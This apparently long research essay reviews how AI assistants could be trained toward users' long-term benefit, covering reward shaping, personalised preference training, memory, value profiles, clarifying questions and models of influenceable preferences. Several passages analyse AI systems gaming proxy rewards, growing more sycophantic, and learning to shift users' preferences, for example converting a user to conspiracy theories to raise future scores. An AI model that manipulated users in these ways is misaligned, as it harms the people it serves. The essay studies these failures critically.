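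The second signal is a prediction. Developers would train a value model on conversations whose outcomes they know, so that it can estimate from a partial conversation how things will turn out. They could then reward each reply for improving the estimate, which gives the assistant frequent feedback about a distant result. Anderson and colleagues suggest a technique called potential-based shaping. If Φ(s) is the predicted outcome at stage s of the conversation, the reward for moving to the next stage s′ becomes

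r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where r is the original reward and γ is the discount on later rewards, between 0 and 1. Over a whole conversation the added terms cancel, apart from a starting value that the assistant can't affect (with Φ set to zero at the end). An assistant therefore can't gain overall by raising the prediction and letting it fall again, and the best strategy is the same as it was without the predictions.

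This guarantee holds only if the real outcome is still part of the reward. If developers drop the follow-up surveys to save money and reward the prediction itself, the prediction becomes another proxy, and the assistant may learn to steer Dana into saying things that the value model associates with good outcomes. As Anderson and colleagues note, shaping helps assign credit for an outcome but, even when used properly, does not specify which outcomes are good.

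The most expensive signal is a direct comparison of whole conversations. Developers would train the assistant to prefer conversations that led to less regret or more clarity, without having to decide which reply was responsible. Anderson and colleagues would combine all of these signals with separate targets for qualities such as truthfulness and support for the user's agency, and set explicit limits on failures such as manipulation.

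Both signals that depend on outcomes arrive late. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so if Dana reported after a year whether she was glad of the advice, her feedback would be about a model that the company had since replaced several times. Her answer might still help train a value model if later assistants behaved similarly enough for the old predictions to apply.

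Attributing a change in wellbeing to an assistant also requires large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a simple trial needs roughly 16/d² people in each. That means 1,600 people per group for an effect of 0.1, the size Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness, and 6,400 for an effect of 0.05. Adjusting for people's earlier scores reduces these numbers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a trial to compare two versions of its assistant, but it could hardly run one for each reply, and the effect of a single reply is presumably much smaller.

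Some critics think that tracking users' wellbeing over time is too intrusive to attempt. Anderson and colleagues accept that it could encourage surveillance, and they want developers to collect as little data as possible, and only from people who have agreed to it. That protects users but weakens the evidence, because people who volunteer for follow-up surveys may differ from those who don't, and the people doing worst may be the least likely to reply.

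Attribution also conflicts with privacy. To work out whether the assistant or something else caused Dana's bad year, a developer would want to know about her health, pay and relationships. A randomised trial needs much less personal information, because random assignment spreads bad years roughly evenly between the groups and each person only has to answer a short survey. But the developer would learn from the trial which version of the assistant did more good on average by the chosen measure, not whether that version was better for Dana.

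## How an AI system could learn what benefits one particular person

To find out what is good for Dana in particular, a developer needs evidence about her. The assistant could ask about her goals, give her a questionnaire on her values, collect her ratings of its replies, record what she does, remember past conversations, and ask her months later whether she regrets anything. Some of this evidence is about how to help her and some is about what she wants, and the two are easy to confuse.

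### What each kind of evidence can show

The table sorts the evidence by the three senses of personalised benefit.

| Evidence | Personal means (what helps her) | Personal goods (what is good for her) | Personal standard (which account of wellbeing to use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | Only her guess about what will work | Strong, if her good depends on what she wants | Her choice, if someone asks her |
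| Value questionnaire | Little | Her general priorities | A hint of the account she accepts |
| Ratings of replies | Which styles she likes at the time | Weak | None |
| Behaviour | What she does after different replies | Weak, because impulses and considered wishes look alike | None |
| Memory of past conversations | Patterns, such as whether reassurance has ever led to a decision | Goals and people she keeps mentioning | Only what she happens to have said |
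| Later reports of regret | Whether the advice worked out in her view | What she cares about after living with the result | Indirect |

The evidence in the last column can show at most which theory Dana accepts or wants the assistant to use, not which one is true of her.

What people say they want from AI seems fairly stable. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI models to behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that the description still reflected their preferences, although 47% chose to edit it, mostly in small ways.

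Ratings depend on the question raters are asked. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026), people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, compared replies to Reddit users who were struggling with self-discipline. The raters favoured human comments polished by an AI model when choosing the most effective reply overall, but polished replies from GPT-4o when choosing the one with the most long-term benefit. A developer would therefore train a different assistant depending on which question the raters answered. Nobody followed up with the Reddit users, so the ratings don't show what happened to them.

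Data about other people can help the assistant decide what to find out about a user, but it may not show what that user wants. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a study of assistants that offer help unprompted, reports that participants often cared about the same broad features of an assistant's behaviour but had opposite preferences about them. An assistant might learn from thousands of users that bluntness matters to people, and still not know that Ravi likes it and Dana doesn't.

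### Two selves behind one record

Behaviour is the most plentiful evidence of what benefits a person, but it is also the hardest to interpret. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest actually hopes someone will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

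They model a user as two selves. The reflective self knows what it wants from a visit to a platform, while the impulsive self simply reacts to whatever is in front of it. Suppose Ravi opens an app that shows short videos about painting. Four numbers describe the visit:

- v is the average value of a video to his reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else he could be doing in that time.
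- q is the probability, after each video, that his reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that a video hooks his impulsive self, so that he watches the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

The visit has two phases. Ravi's reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and gains v − W from each. Once it has had enough, he can leave only when a video fails to hook him, so he watches another p/(1 − p) on average and loses W on each. His expected benefit S and the expected length of his visit T are therefore

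S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Moreishness lengthens the visit but lowers the benefit. The table shows what happens when v is 3 and W is 1.

| Videos on offer | q | p | Average number watched | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original selection | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Videos that interest him for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
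| Videos that are harder still to stop watching | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

A company that saw Ravi's average visit double from five videos to ten could not tell whether his benefit had doubled or halved. If it kept making the videos more moreish, his visits would get longer until they were worth nothing to him. If it made them any more moreish than that, he would expect opening the app to leave him worse off, and would stop using it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, maximising engagement always leaves the user with a benefit of zero. This happens even if the company sincerely wants to help the user, because it misreads his behaviour.

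The company can do better by asking users. If Ravi says he meant to watch five videos and the log shows ten, the five extra videos imply that p is 5/6. Satisfaction surveys also help. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the videos are probably both valuable and moreish. But minimising regret would be a poor objective, because someone who never opens the app has nothing to regret, and some videos that are hard to stop watching are also worth watching.

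The model is based on the assumption that Ravi's reflective self is right about what is good for him. A summative desire theorist would also count the impulsive self's satisfied wants. The model also fits a video feed better than a conversation, because Dana has to type something to continue. Still, her nightly question might come from either self, and the number of messages she sends would be the same in both cases.

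There is some evidence of a similar split in conversations with AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations so that some versions tried to form a relationship with the user and others were cold and formal. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who talked to these versions also reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this grew over the month. They didn't find the versions more helpful, and the month of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health.

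Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the trend may not continue in ordinary use. But the result suggests that people can come to want these conversations more while enjoying them less. An assistant that treated Dana's return each night as proof that it was helping her could therefore be wrong.

### Training one model for many users

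A developer who relies on ratings anyway may want to learn Dana's preferences rather than the average user's. Ordinary preference-based training can't do this. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that such training amounts to taking a vote. If 70 of 100 people choose an encouraging reply over a blunt one, the reward model predicts a 70% chance that any given person, including Ravi, prefers encouragement.

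Training a separate model for each person would be expensive, and few people provide enough ratings. Li and colleagues instead train one shared model along with a small set of numbers for each user. Their method, P-DPO, is a personalised version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It works as follows:

1. The developer collects comparisons and keeps a record of who made each one.
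2. Each user i gets a vector, eᵢ = V·wᵢ. V is a bank of components that all users share, and wᵢ is a list of weights that says how much of each component to use for that person. If one component happened to make replies gentler and another made them blunter, Dana would have a large weight on the first and Ravi on the second. In practice the components have no labels.
3. The program places this vector in front of the user's prompt, where it acts like a few extra words that only the model can read.
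4. Training adjusts V, the weights and the shared model together, so that the model becomes more likely to produce the replies that each person preferred.

For each comparison, the fourth step uses a margin m, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred reply:

m(u) = β [log(π(y₁|x,u) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x,u) / π₀(y₂|x))].

Training then minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

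−[α log σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))].

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, y₁ the reply that the user preferred and y₂ the reply that the user rejected.
- u is the user who made the comparison, and u₀ is a generic user who stands for everyone.
- π(y|x,u) is the probability that the personalised model gives reply y to prompt x from user u.
- π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives that reply. It stays fixed during training.
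- β is a positive number that controls how far the personalised model moves away from the original.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any margin into a number between 0 and 1.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much training emphasises the individual and how much the generic user.

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made the reply Dana preferred twice as likely as before and the one she rejected half as likely. The margin is 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, and σ(0.69) is about 2/3. A larger margin would reduce the loss further, so training continues to raise the likelihood of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. The generic half of the formula lets the model learn what most people like, which gives it a sensible starting point for somebody new.

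One of Li and colleagues' tests shows how literally a model trained with their method can follow preferences. They used comparisons from ten people who had judged summaries of Reddit posts, but replaced the judgements so that seven people always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and gave the other three empty answers, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because someone who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best. The learning is impressive, but no real reader wants an empty summary, and a model might extrapolate just as badly from Dana's preference for reassurance.

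Li and colleagues also trained the method on real preferences from 1,500 people. The personalised model beat ordinary DPO in 62 to 66% of comparisons, with ties counting as wins for both. But GPT-4o judged the replies by simulating the users, and the test covered only 76 replies for 20 people.

### What happened when the users themselves judged

PRISM-X is a much better test, because Kirk and colleagues tested personalisation on the people whose preferences had trained the model. They recruited 530 of the original 1,500, from 52 countries, and had each of them talk to four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was Llama, Meta's open model, unmodified. The second was the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's pooled preferences, and the third used P-DPO with the participant's own vector. The fourth had a description of the participant in its instructions, based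 on either demographic details or a summary of their past preferences. Participants discussed four topics, including their emotional wellbeing, which had not been a topic in the training data.

| Model | Share of first choices after one reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with the unmodified model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual training (P-DPO) | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
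| Unmodified | 22.0% | 0 |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Training on preferences clearly helped, but pooled training produced about three-quarters of the gain without any information about the individual. Individual training added only 1.46 points beyond pooled training. Participants said that, compared with the unmodified model, they would pay 43 cents more a week for the individually trained model and 33 cents more for the pooled one.

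I would not conclude much from the poor results of the written descriptions, because the models that used them were small and wrote the shortest replies, which people tended to rate lower. Commercial assistants may use such descriptions better. The small gap between individual and pooled training may also understate what personalisation can do. People tend to ask about different things, so even a model with pooled training can infer from the topic alone what sort of person is probably asking.

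The two trained models also became more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a 10-point scale, and more relationship-seeking, by 0.63. Participants rated replies with these traits higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Participants favoured specific, concrete replies even more, so their preferences weren't all for flattery. But the training couldn't separate what was useful from what was pleasant. Learning each person's preferences didn't solve this, because if Dana likes flattery more than most people do, P-DPO will learn to flatter her more.

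Participants' behaviour only weakly predicted which model they said they liked best. Measures such as which model a participant spoke to first, or how much they wrote to each one, matched their stated favourite 30 to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users put the models in almost the same overall order as the real ones, but predicted individual people's rankings poorly. The measure was Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 on average when one is random, and −1 when one reverses the other. Tau between the simulated and real users' rankings was 0.22 when the simulated users read the real person's conversations, and 0.11 when they had their own conversations with the models. By comparison, real people's ratings and rankings of the same conversations had a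 tau of 0.57. Simulated users might help a developer choose between two models for everyone, but they are a bad way to check whether a model suits a particular person such as Dana.

### Remembering users and describing them

Most commercial assistants personalise by adding information about the user to the model's instructions. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of this at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you*. For five days, 992 people talked to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model received summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a description of the user based on a long questionnaire for another, and no personal information for the third.

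The table gives the differences from the third group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Memory | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the model knew them and tailored its replies | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Closeness to the model, averaged over the five days | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Accepting impossible suggestions from the model | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Regret about what they had shared or decided | 0.08 | 0.13 |
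| Confidence in their own ability to cope | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Readiness to take the model's advice on the first day | −0.35 | −0.41 |

Only the first and last rows show differences that chance would be unlikely to produce. People noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the model or more able to cope. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of relationship-seeking models also varied whether the model could remember earlier chats, and this had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

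The result for advice on the first day is odd, because the memory group's model had nothing to remember yet. But it already had instructions to personalise its replies, which probably made people less willing to take its advice. The questionnaire group became more willing to take advice over the following days and largely caught up.

Encouragingly, the questionnaire group did not become less comfortable asking other people for advice over the five days, whereas the memory group and the group without personalisation did. The questionnaire group also ended 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable asking an expert than the group without personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model which draws on a file of facts feels more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a friend. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

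The study covered only five days of assigned topics and was designed to detect differences of about 0.3, so it could have missed smaller ones. The models also used only what people had told them and inferred nothing further. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, personal information slightly increased the share of people who followed advice but brought no gain over a chat about hobbies. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that knowing more about a user is enough to help them.

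### Steering answers by a person's values

A description of someone's values might be more useful than a list of facts about her life. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, such as security, achievement and caring for others. People fill in a 57-item questionnaire, and each value gets a score uᵥ that shows how much more or less it matters to them than their average value.

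Few questions involve all 19 values, so a language model first scores how relevant each value is to the user's question (rᵥ is 0, 0.5 or 1). The system then calculates

sᵥ = uᵥ × rᵥ

and emphasises the two values with the highest results. It can also play down relevant values with negative results.

Suppose Ravi asks whether to resign. He scores 1.5 for achievement, 1.1 for stimulation and −0.8 for security, and the relevance of these values to his question is 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each score by its relevance gives 0.75, 0.55 and −0.8, so the reply will emphasise achievement and stimulation and play down security. This reflects his values accurately, but if he has no savings, he may be one of the people who most need to hear about security, even though he cares little about it.

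Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested several ways of steering a small Llama model, using 152 real profiles and invented dilemmas in which values conflict. A second AI model rated which values each reply expressed, and the researchers measured how closely the order of those values matched the person's own (1 is a perfect match).

| Method | Match with the person's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
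| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographic details in the prompt | 0.13 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographic details were nearly useless, which is a good reason not to guess Dana's values from her age and sex. Supplying only the relevant values worked better than supplying all of them. The match was worst for people who most valued power, status or achievement, perhaps because the model's ordinary training discourages it from endorsing such aims.

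When 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed the selected values on a six-point scale, they scored the version that used only the prompt just 0.19 points higher than the unpersonalised one. They didn't rate the version with extra training, which might have done better.

These tests concern whether a reply expresses someone's values, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they are not trying to maximise agreement or predict choices. Nobody received advice about their own life, so the tests can't show whether such advice helps. They also warn that replies that match a person's values may be more persuasive to that person, whoever is doing the persuading.

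### When to ask and when to infer

If Ravi's savings matter to the answer, the assistant could simply ask about them. Each question costs the user some effort, though, and Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study the trade-off with a simple model. A reply involves n choices, such as whether to be formal or brief. The assistant asks about k of them, guesses the rest and gets B wrong. The user's score is

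U = n − k − B,

so one question costs as much as one wrong guess. There are two types of user with opposite tastes, and each person departs from their type on a few choices at random. One answer therefore tells the assistant something about all the others.

Suppose people face ten choices and differ from their type on a tenth of them. An assistant that asks no questions should guess that everyone belongs to the more common type.

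| Share of users who are the common type | Questions | Average score, common type | Average score, rare type | Average score, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| 70% | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 90% | 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| 90% | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Asking one question raises the average score when 70% of users are of the common type, but lowers it when 90% are. In the second case, an assistant that maximised the average would not ask, and the other 10% of users would get a score of 1. A developer who cares about the worst-served users therefore has a reason to make the assistant ask more questions than would maximise the average.

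A good question has an answer that could change what the assistant does. The name of Dana's favourite painter might reveal a lot about her taste without affecting any advice about her job. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to assistants that assign probabilities to several possible profiles of a user. Such an assistant should ask only if the expected improvement in its help outweighs the burden of interrupting the user.

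The right question also depends on what the assistant is unsure about. *Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without a request, distinguishes uncertainty about what someone generally prefers from uncertainty about what they are doing now. An assistant unsure of Dana's general preferences might ask whether she usually wants encouragement, while one unsure of what she is doing now might ask whether she wants it tonight. Sometimes it is better to wait for more evidence. The paper also suggests letting users set an "asking budget" that limits how often the assistant may interrupt them.

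People seem to prefer being asked what they want to having a system infer it. In PRISM-X, participants rated the acceptability of different methods out of 100. Methods that rely on what users deliberately tell the system, such as ratings and stated preferences, averaged 74.2, while methods that infer things from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5. Participants thought chat history was useful but felt that its use gave them less control.

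Park and colleagues assume that the user knows the answer, which is reasonable for tastes and for many goals. Dana can say whether she wants to decide about her job this year, but the effects of earlier reassuring replies are a better guide to whether another will help. I think an assistant should generally ask users what they want and learn from outcomes what helps them get it. It can guess at things like the length of a reply, where a mistake would be trivial and easy to correct, but it should ask before assuming that Dana would accept a lower income. It should also consider when to ask, since Dana may answer impulsively at midnight.

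### What would count as evidence of personalised benefit

Developers have so far personalised assistants' replies to suit what each person likes, including the style of the replies and the values they express. To show that this personalisation benefits people, developers would need to find that people's lives went better because the assistant used information about them in particular.

A trial could randomly assign each user an assistant with their own profile, one with a stranger's profile, or one trained on everybody's pooled preferences. Participants would have to agree in advance that they might get a stranger's profile. If people with their own profile did better months later than people with a stranger's, accurate knowledge of the user must have helped. Without the stranger's-profile group, researchers might mistake an effect of the personal tone for an effect of that knowledge. Similarly,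 the first-day reaction in the study by Akbulut and colleagues had nothing to do with memory. The pooled group would show whether personalisation was worth the effort. Before assigning people to groups, Zhao and colleagues sorted them by how heavily and for how long they had used ChatGPT, and a personalisation trial could sort people by their goals or values in the same way.

Which outcome researchers should measure depends on the sense of benefit they are testing. For personal means, they can measure the same outcome for everyone, such as life satisfaction. For personal goods, they might measure whether Ravi has exhibited and whether Dana has a studio and a steady wage. They should record these goals before the trial starts, so that an assistant can't succeed by talking people into easier ones. No trial can establish that Dana and Ravi need different standards, because the researchers have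 to choose a standard before they can say who did better.

Even a successful trial would show only that personalisation helped people on average. To learn what helps Dana, the assistant could each week choose at random between a comforting style and a challenging one, then compare her weekly scores under each. Suppose her scores have a standard deviation of one point and the better style raises them by half a point. By the same rule of thumb as for a trial with two groups, the assistant would need about 16/0.5² = 64 weeks of each style, or nearly two and a half years in total. Effects on anything slow to change, such as her trust in her own judgement, would also carry over from one week to the next, making the two styles harder to compare. A quick effect on mood might be large enough to detect sooner. For most other outcomes, the developer would have to combine Dana's results with those of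 similar people, and would then need to know which similarities matter.

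## Which preferences count when the system can change them

Combining Dana's results with other people's doesn't help much if her own wants change while the system is learning them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and help her order fast food. She has given two clear instructions, and the assistant can't follow both.

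There is a good case for refusing, because Alice foresaw this request and prepared for it. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that people consent to from goals that others impose on them. They count it as consent when users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, as Alice seems to have done. But people can usually withdraw consent, so it matters why she changed her mind. If she is only hungry, she wrote her first instruction for evenings like this one, but if her doctor has since told her that the diet was unnecessary, the instruction is out of date.

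The assistant may also have caused the change. In a second version of the story, developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and being truly satisfied. She endorses what the assistant did, though she might have found it horrifying at the start.

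### A model in which the person changes

Engineers usually describe a learning system's task as a Markov decision process. Its parts are the possible situations, the actions available to the system, a rule for how each action changes the situation, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that gets the highest total score. The reward function stays the same throughout.

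Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. If s is the situation, θ (theta) the person's state of mind and a the system's action, one step looks like this:

(s, θ) → (s′, θ′), with score R_θ(s, a, s′).

The action can therefore change both the world and the person who judges it. A state of mind includes anything that affects how someone would rate an action, so hunger and false beliefs count along with settled values. Each state of mind has its own reward function, which can score any step, including those taken while the person is in a different state of mind. For example, Alice may have a view at breakfast about what the assistant should do at midnight, but disagree with that view when midnight comes.

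A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every state of mind that the person could reach. Someone then has to decide whose scores the system should maximise. Treating θ as one more fact about the situation and writing a single reward function that takes account of it does not avoid this decision. The function must still give the midnight burger a score, and choosing that score means choosing between the two Alices.

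### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can at each step either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his usual self. Bob's usual self never wants him to see this material, even when he has become a believer, while his believer self always wants him to see it, even when he has stopped believing. No policy is best for both selves, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

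Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at the time, which is roughly what a platform does when it counts clicks. The first time it shows him a conspiracy theory, he still has his usual preferences and rates it −100. He is a believer from then on and rates each further one +100, so the total after two steps is zero.

Whether this is worth doing depends on what the system could earn by leaving him alone. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues give a second example that they describe as mathematically identical, and there the original self scores doing nothing at 10 per step. With that figure, the totals are:

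| Number of steps | Influence Bob at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Over two steps, the system recovers the initial loss from influencing Bob, but its total score is still lower than if it had not influenced him. Over three or more steps, influencing him produces the higher total. The system can learn this just from the higher scores Bob gives once he has changed, without having any goal related to conspiracy theories.

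In an appendix example, Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy. When she is tired, she doesn't want the nudges, but when she has energy, she does, even for times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob from the system would let the trainer nudge Diana. But the possible actions, the scores and the rules of change are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only these must treat Bob and Diana alike.

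One could reply that the model leaves out the important facts, which are that the conspiracy theories are presumably false and that exercise is good for Diana. That seems right, and an objective-list theorist would give the same reply. But a developer who accepts it is relying on a judgement about truth and health, and can no longer claim to be following only what people want.

### Eight candidate objectives

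Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, several of which resemble ones developers already use. The table applies them to Bob, who starts as his usual self unless noted otherwise.

| Objective | What the system maximises | What happens to Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of the steps' scores, each given by the person's state of mind at that step | It converts him if it has at least three steps | It gains by making people easier to satisfy |
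| Final reward | The sum of all the steps' scores, given by the state of mind in which the person ends up | It converts him even if it has only one step | Any influence succeeds if the person approves at the end |
| Initial reward | The same sum, given by the state of mind in which the person starts | It leaves him alone, but if he starts as a believer it keeps him one | It locks people in, and can make them miserable later |
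| Natural-shifts reward | The same sum, given at each step by the states of mind the person would probably have had without the system | It leaves him alone | It gives up on helping people improve beyond what would have happened anyway, and can still favour bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the person's states of mind on the course they would have taken without the system | It leaves him alone | It rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
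| Myopic reward | The score of the present step alone, given by the present state of mind | It leaves him alone, but if he is already a believer it keeps him one | It still favours quick tricks, and is bad at anything that takes time |
| Privileged reward | The sum of all the steps' scores, given by one state of mind that the developers consider correct | It depends which one they choose | Someone has to choose, and the best policy may still move the person away from that state of mind |
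| ParetoUD | No sum: every reachable state of mind must rank the policy at least as high as doing nothing, and no other such policy may be better for one of them without being worse for another | It leaves him alone | Often only inaction qualifies |

Idealised preferences, such as those derived through coherent extrapolated volition, are a kind of privileged reward. A recommender system trained on clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Ordinary preference-based training resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because raters judge a response after it has affected them, but it resembles myopic reward if each reply counts as a step. Carroll and colleagues offer these comparisons as rough correspondences that depend on idealised assumptions, such as that the system can infer the user's state of mind from what it observes.

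Real-time reward can also favour an action that every version of the person opposes, which is a worse problem than its treatment of Bob. Suppose someone's usual self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while their influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains by keeping the person in the state of mind that gives higher scores.

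Initial reward can still give a system an incentive to prevent change, although the system gains nothing by changing preferences that never enter its score. If Bob starts as a believer in conspiracy theories and then happens to lose interest, the system's best policy is to draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a man called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even if he would have come to question them. Asking people again later doesn't reliably solve this, because someone the system has kept in one state of mind will probably ask to stay there.

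A system can also influence people without trying to persuade them. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a person and a robot fill orders for onion soup, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job he does more often. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a person who likes handling onions can collect more reward than one who likes delivering plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and learns to like handling onions. A robot that maximises initial reward has an incentive to stop a person who likes delivering plates from ever trying onions.

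ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows influence that all of a person's possible selves would welcome. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may talk Taylor into either career. This is an advantage over inaction, but the rule gives no basis for choosing between the careers. If all of Dana's possible selves thought another year of indecision was the worst outcome, an assistant following the rule could push her out of nursing or talk her into staying, and either would count as success.

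This rule would probably recommend inaction much of the time, because a single possible self can veto a change, and there may be a version of almost anyone who would object to almost anything. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and object that inaction always satisfies the rule. That isn't quite right, because doing nothing fails the efficiency condition whenever some policy is better for one self and worse for none, as in Taylor's case.

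It is also unclear what doing nothing means for an assistant. If Dana asks her nightly question and gets no answer, that will affect her too. Researchers who study how social media platforms amplify content face the same difficulty, and have compared recommendation systems with chronological feeds, random recommendations and no platform at all. An assistant following any of the three objectives that refer to life without the system (natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD) could give different advice depending on which comparison its developer picked.

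### Why changing the planning horizon doesn't solve it

Denton and colleagues want developers to look further ahead than the next reply. Others have argued the opposite, reasoning that a system that ignores the future has no reason to change people for later gain. Carroll and colleagues show that either approach removes some kinds of influence and may encourage others.

A short horizon protects Bob. Converting him loses the system 110 points at the first step (−100 instead of 10) and gains it 90 at each later one, so a system that plans only two steps ahead won't do it. But a misleading headline works in a single step. It gets the click immediately, and a system that looks one step ahead doesn't account for the reader trusting the platform less afterwards. A longer horizon would account for this loss of trust, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.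 However, a longer horizon also lets a system learn slower kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive use.

Carroll and colleagues prove that the danger grows with the horizon in a simple class of cases, where the person has two possible states of mind, nothing happens by chance and the change is irreversible. A system that maximises real-time reward will always choose to change the person once its horizon is long enough, provided that the changed person can give a higher long-run average score per step than the unchanged person ever could. Any loss from making the change is fixed, while the gain recurs at every later step, so the total gain eventually exceeds the loss.

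Outside this class, the pattern can be less regular. In one constructed example from the paper's appendix, changing the person takes two steps and loses 20 points, and the changed person's enthusiasm then fades by one point per step. Influence is the best policy for horizons of six to fifteen steps, but not for horizons of two to five steps or of sixteen or more. A developer who tested only horizons of four and twenty steps would miss the problem.

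A system can also have a longer horizon than its developers think. Suppose a video platform chooses each recommendation by its predicted effect on how long the user will watch in that session, and regularly retrains its predictions on the results of its own recommendations. With accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the same policy as planning for the whole session, even though the system appears to look only one recommendation ahead. Similarly, if an assistant chose each reply by the predicted chance that Dana would still be a subscriber next year, it would in effect have a horizon of a year.

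### Earlier, later and combined selves

Philosophers have discussed preferences that change for much longer than engineers have, usually by considering a person making choices for herself. Carroll and colleagues adapt one case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He hasn't pursued it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score every step of that life at −10. A system that maximised his initial preferences would push him into poetry and encourage him to stay there for as long as it ran.

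Derek said in advance that he would accept being unhappy, so his unhappiness isn't a decisive objection by itself. But the later Derek no longer shares the ambition, so he is suffering for something he doesn't want. Initial reward looks like a version of the "present-aim" theory Parfit discussed, on which it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. Someone who follows present aims, though, can revise the plan when the aims change. If the assistant likewise consulted Derek's current preferences at every step, it would stop encouraging him once he hated poetry. The same approach would not help Bob once he was a believer, because he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

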